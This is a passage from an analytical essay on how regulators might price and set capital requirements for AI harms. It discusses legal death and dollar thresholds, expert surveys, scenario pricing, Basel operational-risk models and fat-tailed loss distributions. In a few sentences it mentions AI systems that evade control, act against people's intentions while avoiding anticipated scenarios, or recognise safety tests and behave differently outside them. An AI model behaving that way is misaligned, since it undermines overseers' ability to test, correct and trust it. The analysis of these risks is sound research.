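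Awards for privacy and discrimination are also poor guides to the size of a harm. In 2024, Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had lost control of personal data in a leak. The leak affected about 533 million accounts. No court has ordered the same award for all of them, which would exceed €50 billion. For several kinds of job discrimination, US federal law caps combined damages for emotional harm and punishment at $50,000 against small employers and $300,000 against the largest, so the same harm can lead to an award six times as large against a bigger firm.

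### Whose model did the damage?

Setting a developer's capital requirement would also require an estimate of that developer's share of the harm. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. These experiments measured what each model can do in a controlled conversation. Outside the experiments, a voter might use two chatbots, read AI-written posts from a third and watch television, and nobody records which of them changed the vote.

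The shares might not even add up to the total. Suppose two campaigns use models from different developers, and each wins 2,000 votes from the other. The models' combined effect on the margin is zero, but removing either one alone would change the margin by 4,000 votes. A regulator could assign each developer a large loss or none, and both answers would be consistent with the facts.

### Can things be compared without a common unit?

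Philosophers call two goods incommensurable when no common unit measures both. They disagree about whether people can still compare such goods rationally.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treats two options as incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a regulator cannot say which is worse, a year in which AI fraud costs $1 billion or a year in which undisclosed AI agents write half of all political messages before an election. If the two years were equally bad, raising the fraud to $1.01 billion would make the fraud year worse. If the regulator still cannot say which is worse after that change, the years were not equally bad, and no dollar figure for the messages is exactly right. Raz also argues that refusing to exchange some goods for money is part of having them, so someone who would sell a friendship at the right price does not understand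 friendship.

Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that goods differ in how people should value them, not only in how much. People use commodities but respect persons, for example, and she thinks citizens should settle the value of shared goods by giving one another reasons rather than by adding up private payments. On this view, the respondents who protested that Exxon should pay were answering as citizens, although the survey was designed to measure only what they would pay as customers.

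Ruth Chang thinks Raz infers too quickly that things without a common unit can't be compared. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless sculptor, and a series of small improvements leads from that sculptor up to Michelangelo. It would be odd if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Other philosophers reply that "more creative" is simply vague.

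Cass Sunstein, whose defence of pricing deaths appeared earlier, also wrote *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), which argues that forcing some goods onto a single scale distorts how people think those goods should be valued. The two positions are compatible, because a price can help an official choose between safeguards without implying that a life should be valued in the same way as money.

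Chang's view fits regulation best. A regulator can reasonably judge that a stolen national election is worse than a $1 million fraud, and that a $50 billion fraud is worse than one misleading message. In cases between those extremes, there may be no fact about which harm is worse. As with extinction, a rough range of prices may still be enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. But a range from $10 million to $10 billion is nearly useless for setting a capital requirement, because the developer has to hold a definite amount.

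### Rights that the law protects without a price

The European Union's AI Act (2024) aims to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law without pricing them. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but does not require anyone to state severity in money. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It classes most systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems.

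The Act sets fines for banned practices of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the maximum depends on the company's size, the maximum fines for two firms that carried out identical manipulation could differ by billions of euros. The fines would therefore be a poor estimate of what the voters had lost.

Rights can be limited without being priced. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows governments to limit most rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A court might have to decide, for instance, whether a ban on undisclosed AI canvassing restricts free expression more than protecting voters requires. Judges regularly make such comparisons without a common unit and give reasons for them. But the court would rule that the ban is lawful or unlawful, and an analyst cannot add that ruling to the cost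 of a cyberattack.

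## What prices per death do AI laws and company policies imply?

Lawmakers and AI companies have defined catastrophic harm in terms of both deaths and dollars. California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, requires large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they manage them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives an apparent price of $20 million per life.

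### Deaths beside dollars

The same figures appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for the most serious risks, defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey led from MIT, uses the highest death toll, defining catastrophic harm as more than 1 million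 deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

None of these definitions includes a price per death. The last column of the table divides the lowest monetary loss by the lowest number of deaths that each definition allows.

| Definition | Date | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
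| New York, RAISE Act as amended | In force January 2027 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI, risk management framework | August 2025 | More than 100 killed | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
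| MIT survey | Late 2025 | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

The $100 million figure assumes 2,000 people and $200 billion. OpenAI's wording also fits any figure from about $20 million (nearly 10,000 people and $200 billion) to about $500 million (2,000 people and nearly $1 trillion).

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, with low and high test values of about $8.1 million and $20.1 million. The prices per death implied by the California and New York laws and xAI's policy fall within that range. The price implied by OpenAI's policy is about seven times the $14.2 million figure, and the one implied by the MIT survey is less than a hundredth of it. At $14.2 million per death, $100 billion corresponds to about 7,000 deaths, and a million deaths to $14.2 trillion.

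The row for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

Most developers define their cyberattack thresholds by what a model can do, such as finding unknown software flaws, rather than by deaths or damage. Jackson and colleagues found this when they compared the published frameworks of Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and others. Magic, a smaller developer, mentions $1 million, but as the attacker's computing budget rather than the victims' loss.

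### Why an "or" is not an exchange rate

These pairs can reasonably be read as prices if drafters set each trigger at the smallest harm that justifies the legal duties. Harms at the two triggers would then be equally bad, and dividing the dollar trigger by the number of people would give the drafters' price for a life. Sunstein and Viscusi similarly argue that regulators reveal a price when they buy one safeguard and reject another. But a legislator who writes "50 people or $1 billion" does not exchange money for fewer deaths, as a regulator does when buying a safeguard.

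The drafting history also counts against the argument. An early California Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes a trigger of more than 100 people, and a later one describes a trigger of more than 50. The $1 billion stayed the same, so the implied price doubled from $10 million to $20 million. It is more plausible that legislators wanted to cover smaller incidents than that they had come to value lives twice as highly. New York made the same change. The original RAISE Act used 100 deaths, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, and legislators later adopted California's definition.

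If the drafters had been using an exchange rate between deaths and money, they would presumably have let the two kinds of harm add up. Suppose an incident kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. At $20 million a death, the total harm is $1.7 billion, which is well above the money trigger, but the incident meets neither condition. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody would meet one, because the law counts a serious injury the same as a death, though few people would value the two equally.

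OpenAI's legal framework gives only a number of deaths, which OpenAI presents as one part of its definition. An incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would pass California's threshold but not OpenAI's figure.

The "or" does commit legislators to attaching the same legal consequences to both kinds of harm. In California, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing both kinds of catastrophic risk, and summarize its assessments of them when it releases a new model. If either kind of harm occurs, the developer must report it to the state within 15 days. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is $1 million per violation in California, and $3 million for repeated violations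 in New York.

These consequences do not grow with the harm. A developer has the same duty to report an incident that kills 51 people as one that kills 5 million. That is sensible for a reporting rule, but a capital requirement has to distinguish between the two.

The pairs are still weak evidence about what people find reasonable. A legislator who valued a life at $100,000 would see 50 deaths as a $5 million harm, and would have little reason to regulate that while ignoring $900 million of property damage. The MIT definition is odd in the opposite direction, because it classes a $100 billion loss as catastrophic but not 900,000 deaths, which would come to about $12.8 trillion at the official value.

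### The MIT expert survey

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a three-round Delphi panel between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risk domains, including discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the domains they knew, so each domain had between 34 and 163 experts.

For each domain, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) to show how likely each level was over the next five years. A rubric described each level in ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, financial loss, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy.

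Under "business as usual", with no new safeguards against AI risks, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the average stayed above 10% in five domains and did not fall below 5% in any. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary, argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

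The result is less extreme than it sounds because the financial trigger is fairly low. GovAI estimates that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year. If losses accumulate over the five years, AI would reach the $100 billion trigger by raising cybercrime costs by only 4%. The experts also specialize in AI risk and, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, may be more worried than other people.

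The 18 probabilities also aren't enough to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because that depends on how the catastrophes are correlated. If each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated, but did not ask about combinations.

Converting the answers into dollars is even harder, because we don't know which kind of catastrophe each expert had in mind. The average probability for false information was 12.8%. The expected loss over five years is $12.8 billion if the experts were imagining a $100 billion financial loss, but about $1.8 trillion if they were imagining a million deaths, using the official value of a statistical life. The rubric also includes a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust, for which there is no dollar figure.

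### Levels that rank harms but do not add up

The top three levels of the rubric show how loosely the areas of harm match. The last column again comes from division, taking 100 people as the lower end of the severe level.

| Level | People | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | About $1 million |
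| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | $1 million at the lower end, $10,000 at the upper end |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | $100,000 at the lower end |

The rubric Saeri and colleagues used puts an authoritarian takeover at the same level as a $100 million financial loss. They recognize the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They used the rubric anyway because they needed one scale for 24 very different risks, and they think fixing the mismatches would take a separate expert study.

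The financial trigger for the catastrophic level was originally $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change multiplied the implied price of a death by ten, though it wasn't based on the value of life. It also left some losses, such as one of $50 billion, without a level.

Even a perfectly matched rubric would only rank harms. On a scale from 1 to 5, the step from 4 to 5 may be far larger than the step from 1 to 2. For example, a risk that is certain to cause a $50 million loss (level 3) has the same average score as one that is equally likely to cause almost no loss (level 1) or a $100 billion loss (level 5). But the second risk has an expected loss of about $50 billion, a thousand times that of the first.

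The same thing happens in the survey's results. Dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers both have an average severity of 3.49, but the probability of catastrophe is 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. False information has a slightly lower average severity, 3.44, and a 12.8% probability of catastrophe. Average severity therefore leaves out much of the difference in the worst outcomes, which matter most for capital.

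An analyst could still compute a value-at-risk (VaR) from the survey, since it needs only a ranking of severity levels. But every domain has at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the five-year 99% VaR is "catastrophic" for all 24, which doesn't help a regulator tell them apart. An analyst could not compute an expected shortfall from the levels alone.

Many organizations combine a severity scale with a likelihood scale in a grid called a risk matrix, and some multiply the two scores. A 30% chance of losing $20 million might score 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and a 0.5% chance of losing $50 billion might score 2 and 5. Both risks then score 10 overall, but their expected losses are $6 million and $250 million. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can even rank the smaller of two risks higher. He found them least reliable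 when severe events are rare and mild ones common, which is the usual pattern for AI harms.

### Two official ways to combine harms

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assigns an explicit dollar value to casualties in its National Risk Index so that it can add them to other losses. The index covers 18 natural hazards, such as hurricanes and wildfires. For each place and hazard, FEMA multiplies what is exposed by how often the hazard strikes and by the share typically lost when it does, with separate calculations for buildings, people, and crops or livestock. In the 2023 version, FEMA valued each death at $11.6 million and counted ten injuries as one death.

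A county that expects half a death, five injuries and $3 million of building damage a year would have an expected annual loss of $14.6 million. FEMA then adjusts the total for how vulnerable the community is and how well it can recover. Anyone who thinks $11.6 million per death is too low can replace it and recalculate, which is impossible when the price is only implied by a threshold of deaths or monetary damage.

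The British government scores harms instead of pricing them all. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes a reasonable worst case for each risk, such as a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid. Officials score each scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy, essential services, the environment and public behaviour. They then combine the scores into one impact level and plot it against likelihood. The top level starts in the tens of billions of pounds for economic damage and above 1,000 for deaths. Equating these thresholds implies a price of roughly £10 million per death.

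The American method produces a sum that a regulator could use in a loss distribution, but only because FEMA counts only losses to buildings, people and agriculture. The British method can include public outrage and damage to international relations, but it produces a score rather than a sum of money, so the result can't be compared with capital. It would suit epistemic damage better, although a regulator would still have to decide what counts as a 3 or a 4. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but describes its approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage. The 2023 edition of the British register lists AI among the long-term "chronic" risks, which it describes without placing them on the matrix.

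## Can probabilities be attached to AI harms that have never happened?

FEMA can use records of past hurricanes to estimate how often they hit a county. The AI harms that would dominate a loss distribution have no such records. Even if everyone agreed on a price for each harm, an analyst would still need to know how likely each one is.

### From known frequencies to unimagined events

If an analyst has records of many similar events, as a motor insurer has for car crashes, they can calculate a frequency. For other events, the analyst can describe what might happen but not how often. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this "uncertainty" to distinguish it from measurable risk. There are also events that nobody has thought of.

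Carpenter and colleagues want insurance underwriters to estimate losses for AI catastrophe scenarios. They think the special difficulty with AI is that it could cause events no one has imagined. A drug regulator, by contrast, may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but it knows what liver damage is and roughly what it costs.

Most kinds of AI harm include some events with a record and others without one.

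| Harm | Events with some record | Events people can describe but not count |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Ransomware, invoice fraud | A worm that causes $100 billion of damage |
| Mass-casualty misuse | None | An epidemic started with AI's help |
| Epistemic damage | Fraud with cloned voices | AI persuasion that decides a national election |
| Loss of control | Minor failures during tests | People permanently unable to switch off AI systems |

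Events that nobody has imagined could belong to any row. They probably matter most for loss of control, because a capable AI system might find routes that people had not considered.

Not everyone accepts Knight's distinction. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets they accept or refuse. On this view, anyone who can describe an event can give it a probability, as the experts in SaferAI's study and the MIT survey did. But two well-informed people can then give very different numbers without either making a mistake that a regulator could point to, which is awkward when a rule based on those numbers may cost a developer billions of dollars.

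An analyst can ask experts how likely AI is to cause more than $100 billion of damage next year by any route, including routes nobody has described. If the experts say 2%, and the scenarios they can describe add up to 0.5%, they are leaving 1.5 percentage points for everything else. Carpenter and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible events. However, the analyst cannot check those 1.5 points or tell a developer how to reduce them.

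### Pricing invented catastrophes

Carpenter and colleagues call their procedure "dark speculation". In each round, an agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe, specifying who acts, where and when, what the AI system contributes, and how each step leads to the next. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who decide what risks an insurer accepts and at what price, estimates the probability of the event and the loss if it happens. They also update their estimates for catastrophes that have occurred. The agency combines all the estimates so far, publishes the result with the story, and starts the next round.

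Having underwriters assign probabilities to scenarios that other people wrote is meant to control exaggeration. Someone who has spent weeks inventing a disaster may start to believe in it, while an underwriter can give it a probability close to zero.

The mathematical version is a jump process, in which a quantity mostly changes gradually but occasionally drops:

value at time t = trend + small random changes − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

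N is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, so the expected catastrophic loss is λ × ξ a year. The procedure ignores the trend and the small changes.

Unlike SaferAI's output, this model describes how losses vary from year to year, so an analyst could use it to calculate a value-at-risk (VaR). Suppose that three rounds produce these invented estimates:

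| Scenario | Annual probability | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | $1 billion | $5 million |
| B | 0.3% | $10 billion | $30 million |
| C | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million |

The expected loss is $135 million a year. The 99% VaR is zero, because there is a 99.1% chance that none of the three stories happens. If the agency adds a fourth story with a 0.2% probability and a $1 billion loss, the expected loss rises by only $2 million, but the 99% VaR jumps to $1 billion because the chance of some loss now exceeds 1%. A capital requirement based on VaR could therefore depend on how many stories the agency wrote.

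Carpenter and colleagues are also inconsistent about how to combine stories of the same kind, adding their expected losses in one formula and averaging them in another. If ten stories about biological weapons each have an expected loss of $1 million a year, the combined figure is $10 million if they are added and $1 million if they are averaged. Adding is right if the stories describe separate events, and averaging if each is a sample of the same danger. Stories that specify a street corner and a time of day describe separate events, but each is so improbable that the agency might need thousands of them to cover the danger.

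### What the model proves

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who does not speculate will underestimate the expected loss. If the analyst notices a danger only with probability π, the estimate for that danger is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ is its annual probability and ξ is the resulting loss. For a danger with a 0.5% annual probability and a $10 billion loss, which the analyst has a 20% chance of noticing, the shortfall is $40 million a year. They also prove that speculation helps most in the early rounds, and that each kind of risk has a best round at which to stop.

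However, these proofs measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates rather than against the true expected loss. Suppose the true probability of that scenario is 0.25%, half what the underwriters think. The true expected loss is then $25 million a year, while the underwriters estimate $50 million. The analyst who does not speculate estimates $10 million on average, which is closer to the true figure. The model gives a good reason to write the stories, but it doesn't show that underwriters can price them.

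The results also assume that the average loss is finite, which is not true in some models of catastrophes. They assume that catastrophes arrive independently at a steady rate, but Carpenter and colleagues expect real attacks to cluster, for example after criminals discover a new software flaw. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that an AI system acting against people's intentions might avoid the scenarios people had published and prepared for. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce that danger but make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

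### The terrorism insurance exercise

The procedure extends an exercise US insurers already carry out. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra cost. The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), and insurers then reduced the terrorism cover they offered. Congress created a programme in which the federal government shares large terrorism losses with insurers.

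The programme collects data from insurers every year. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) requires all but small insurers to estimate how much they would have to pay under their existing policies after a new hypothetical attack, and how much of that the government and their reinsurers would cover.

The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives insurers' projected losses for two attack scenarios. For the 2026 scenario, a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Virginia, insurers projected losses of about $14.6 billion, nearly $13 billion of it from the cyber part. The previous year's scenario, an attack in New Jersey, produced projected losses of only $1.5 billion.

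The Treasury told insurers where the imaginary attack happened, how many people it killed or injured and how much property it damaged. Insurers know which buildings and workers they cover, so they mainly had to apply their own policies to those details. The exercise is a precedent for estimating the severity of an imaginary event but not its frequency, because the Treasury did not ask how likely the attack was.

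It is an incomplete precedent even for severity. The Treasury leaves out liability claims, in which victims sue someone they blame for the attack, because insurers cannot reasonably project them. Most of an AI developer's losses from a catastrophe would probably come from such claims.

The Treasury does use probabilities in a separate computer model of cyberattacks. In one exercise, it simulated a ransomware worm 10,000 times, using a portfolio based on data from 61 insurers. The average annual loss was $239 million, the 99% VaR was $3.3 billion and the 99.9% VaR was $49 billion. The ten worst simulated years account for at least a fifth of that average. Running more simulations would not make the assumed frequency of such worms more accurate.

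Damage estimates differ even for past worms. The Treasury cites $4 billion in damage from the 2017 WannaCry worm, four times the estimate that Halstead and Righetti use.

### Borrowing a distribution from something similar

Perrier suggests filling gaps in the data with "lookalike" distributions, borrowed from similar activities that do not use AI. In the example, a company replaces manual picking in its warehouse with AI-driven robots. An analyst could start with records of how long older machines take, then allow for a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

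F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_old(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Each F is the probability that picking takes no longer than t. Experts choose ε and the shape of the extreme part, and the analyst revises both as data on the robots come in.

These choices are easy to get wrong. Perrier also models an AI system that forecasts demand, with a 2% chance of drawing its error from a distribution meant to represent extreme mistakes. Those errors average about 3.7 percentage points, while the system's ordinary errors average about 8 in size, and most of the errors meant to be extreme are smaller than a typical ordinary one.

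The analyst must also decide how a failure at one stage affects the others. Perrier tries two methods on a company that forecasts demand, picks goods and delivers them. A copula joins the distributions for the three stages using chosen correlations. A Markov chain moves the system between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure, with a set probability for each move. The results are in arbitrary units of time or cost.

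| Method | 95% VaR without AI | 95% VaR with AI throughout | 95% ES without AI | 95% ES with AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | 42.8 | 30.6 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | 91.4 | 166.6 | 129.8 | 210.8 |

AI lowers the VaR by 29% with the first method and raises it by 82% with the second. Expected shortfall (ES) rises with both, but by very different amounts.

The choice of analogue matters even more for an AI catastrophe. Suppose an analyst wants the annual probability of a $10 billion accident at an AI developer. One possible analogue is nuclear power. Five reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have had severe accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, a rate of 0.025% per reactor per year. Another is the Space Shuttle, also a dangerous and complex technology, which was destroyed on two of its 135 flights, or 1.5% of flights.

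If a year at the developer has the same chance of disaster as one reactor-year, the expected loss is $2.5 million and the 99% VaR is zero. If it has the same chance as one Shuttle flight, the expected loss is $148 million and the 99% VaR is $10 billion. It is also unclear whether a year of AI development corresponds to one flight or ten.

Updating would correct the warehouse model quickly because the company handles shipments every day. Correcting an estimate for catastrophes would take far longer, because five years without one are compatible with any annual probability up to about 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

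### Why bank regulators abandoned a similar model

Banks have already tried to model rare losses of many kinds, with much better data than AI regulators would have. Operational risk is the risk of losing money through failed procedures, staff misconduct, faulty computer systems or outside events, and it includes fraud and many lawsuits. From the mid-2000s, the Basel rules allowed banks to use the advanced measurement approach (AMA) to calculate the capital they had to hold against it. If a supervisor approved a bank's model, the capital requirement equalled the model's output, as the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) explains.

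The model had to estimate the 99.9% VaR of a year's operational losses. Banks combined records of their own losses, records of other banks' losses, hypothetical scenarios, and judgements about their business and controls. They were free to choose how to weight these four inputs.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the approach. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cited the approach's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' results hard to compare and weakened confidence in their capital ratios. All the losses were already measured in money, so these problems did not come from the lack of a common unit.

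Two competent banks could easily disagree when estimating a 99.9% VaR. Suppose each has 25 large losses a year. Over a thousand years, each would have 25,000 losses, so the 99.9% VaR depends mainly on the loss size that only one in 25,000 exceeds. But ten years of records contain only 250 losses. In both banks' records, one loss in ten exceeds $5 million and one in a hundred exceeds $25 million.

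One bank fits a lognormal curve through those two points and gets about $300 million for the one-in-25,000 loss. The other assumes that losses keep getting ten times rarer with every fivefold increase in size, and gets about $1.2 billion. Neither bank has enough data to rule out the other's estimate.

The committee's announcement gave no figure for how much real results varied. One indication is that BNP Paribas's operational risk charge rose by 60% when the bank replaced its model with the standard formula, according to *SMA*, a collection of news stories on the trade site Risk.net. The model had covered just over two-thirds of the total. If the rest did not change, the formula required nearly twice as much as the model for the same business. We cannot tell from this difference which figure was more accurate.

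Some researchers thought the proposed replacement was worse. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) found that its results generally varied more between banks than results from fitting loss data, and that it responded poorly when a bank's risks changed. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, also criticized it as unstable. Both papers studied the 2016 draft, which the committee revised before adopting the final version in December 2017.

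### The formula that replaced the models

The final formula, in the rulebook that the BIS publishes, multiplies two numbers. One is based on the bank's size, measured by income and expenses in its accounts. The other is a multiplier that compares its average past losses with the size-based number:

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (15 × average annual loss / B)^0.8)

B is the size-based number, and the average normally covers ten years. A bank with a size measure of €2 billion has a B of €270 million. If it has lost an average of €18 million a year, the multiplier is 1 and it needs €270 million of capital. If its average losses double, the requirement rises by only 24%, to €335 million.

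With no past losses, the multiplier falls to its minimum of 0.54 and the bank needs €146 million. Applied to AI catastrophes, this rule would perversely give developers the largest discount simply because no catastrophe had happened yet. National regulators can also choose to ignore past losses. Australia leaves them out and Canada includes them, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association for operational risk managers.

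US regulators also want to stop using banks' own models for operational risk. Their March 2026 proposal would end the model-based approaches for banks with at least $700 billion in assets and introduce an explicit operational risk requirement, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). For market risk, it would replace VaR with a measure based on expected shortfall. The comment period ended on June 18.

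*Don't let the SMA kill op risk modelling*, an article on Risk.net, argues that the failure of the advanced measurement approach (AMA) discredits one way of calculating operational risk capital, but not the idea of holding it. This is a fair point, because each bank ran its own model and benefited from a low result. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure in which the same underwriters could price the same scenarios for every AI developer. The underwriters' estimates would be easier to compare, but could all be too high or all be too low.

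### A threshold crossed once in a thousand years

Regulators backtest a VaR model by counting how often losses exceed its estimate. For market risk, they compare a one-day 99% VaR with losses over about 250 trading days. Losses should exceed an accurate estimate two or three times a year, so ten breaches are strong evidence of a bad model.

Losses should exceed a 99.9% annual VaR only once in a thousand years on average. Suppose a developer's estimate is so low that the true probability of exceeding it is 1% a year instead of 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a breach, compared with 99% for an accurate estimate. A regulator would have to wait about 300 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach.

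Combining records from many companies would speed this up. A hundred banks produce a thousand years of records in a decade, but five AI developers would need two centuries. Their records would also overlap, because the companies build similar systems and face the same attackers.

AI systems would not stay the same for nearly that long. Developers release new models every few months, and each may have abilities that earlier ones lacked, so even a perfect record of last year's losses describes a different hazard from the current one. Safety tests before release can only partly replace loss records, because models can often recognize a test and may behave differently outside it.

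A regulator can still check forecasts of more common losses. Losses should exceed a 90% annual VaR about once in ten years, and minor incidents should happen about as often as the forecasters expect. Forecasters who do badly on these checks deserve less trust on catastrophes, but doing well would not show that their catastrophe forecasts are accurate. The two imaginary banks agreed on the one-in-a-hundred loss, but their estimates of the one-in-25,000 loss differed by a factor of four.

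## What happens to VaR and expected shortfall when the tail is fat?

One of the two imaginary banks assumed that losses become ten times rarer with every fivefold increase in size. A distribution with that pattern has a fat tail, which means that extreme losses become rare so slowly that they can dominate the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss L exceeds x is

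P(L > x) = (m/x)^α, for any x of at least m

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α is the tail index, which determines how quickly larger losses become less likely. Doubling a loss threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, so the probability halves if α is 1 and falls to a quarter if α is 2. The bank's assumption corresponds to an α of about 1.43.

When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) shows how easily this can happen. Dividing $1 million by a random number between 0 and 1 gives a result that follows a Pareto distribution with an α of 1. Half the time the result is below $2 million. Results between $1 million and $10 million contribute $2.3 million to the mean. Results between $10 million and $100 million are ten times larger and ten times rarer, so they contribute another $2.3 million, and so does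 every tenfold range after that.

### From the tail index to expected shortfall

Setting the probability in the Pareto formula to 1 − q gives the value-at-risk (VaR):

VaR(q) = m × (1 − q)^(−1/α)

Expected shortfall (ES) averages VaR over every level from q to 1:

ES(q) = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ m(1 − u)^(−1/α) du = VaR(q) × α/(α − 1)

The integral is finite only if α is above 1. The result can also be derived without the integral. Losses beyond the VaR follow a Pareto distribution with the same α and the VaR as its minimum, and the mean of any Pareto distribution is its minimum times α/(α − 1).

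Suppose that an AI developer loses at least $1 million every year and that its annual loss follows a Pareto distribution.

| Tail index α | 99% VaR | α/(α − 1) | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 million | 2 | $20 million |
| 1.5 | $21.5 million | 3 | $64.6 million |
| 1.1 | $65.8 million | 11 | $724 million |
| 1.01 | $95.5 million | 101 | $9.65 billion |
| 0.9 | $167 million | none | infinite |

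Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 triples the VaR but raises the ES elevenfold. Lowering it from 1.1 to 1.01 raises the ES another thirteenfold. A small error in α can therefore affect the ES far more than a disagreement over the monetary value of a death.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out that VaR is always finite, even when ES is not. The $167 million VaR in the last row looks like an ordinary figure and does not show that the average loss beyond it is infinite.

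### Why a long record can mislead

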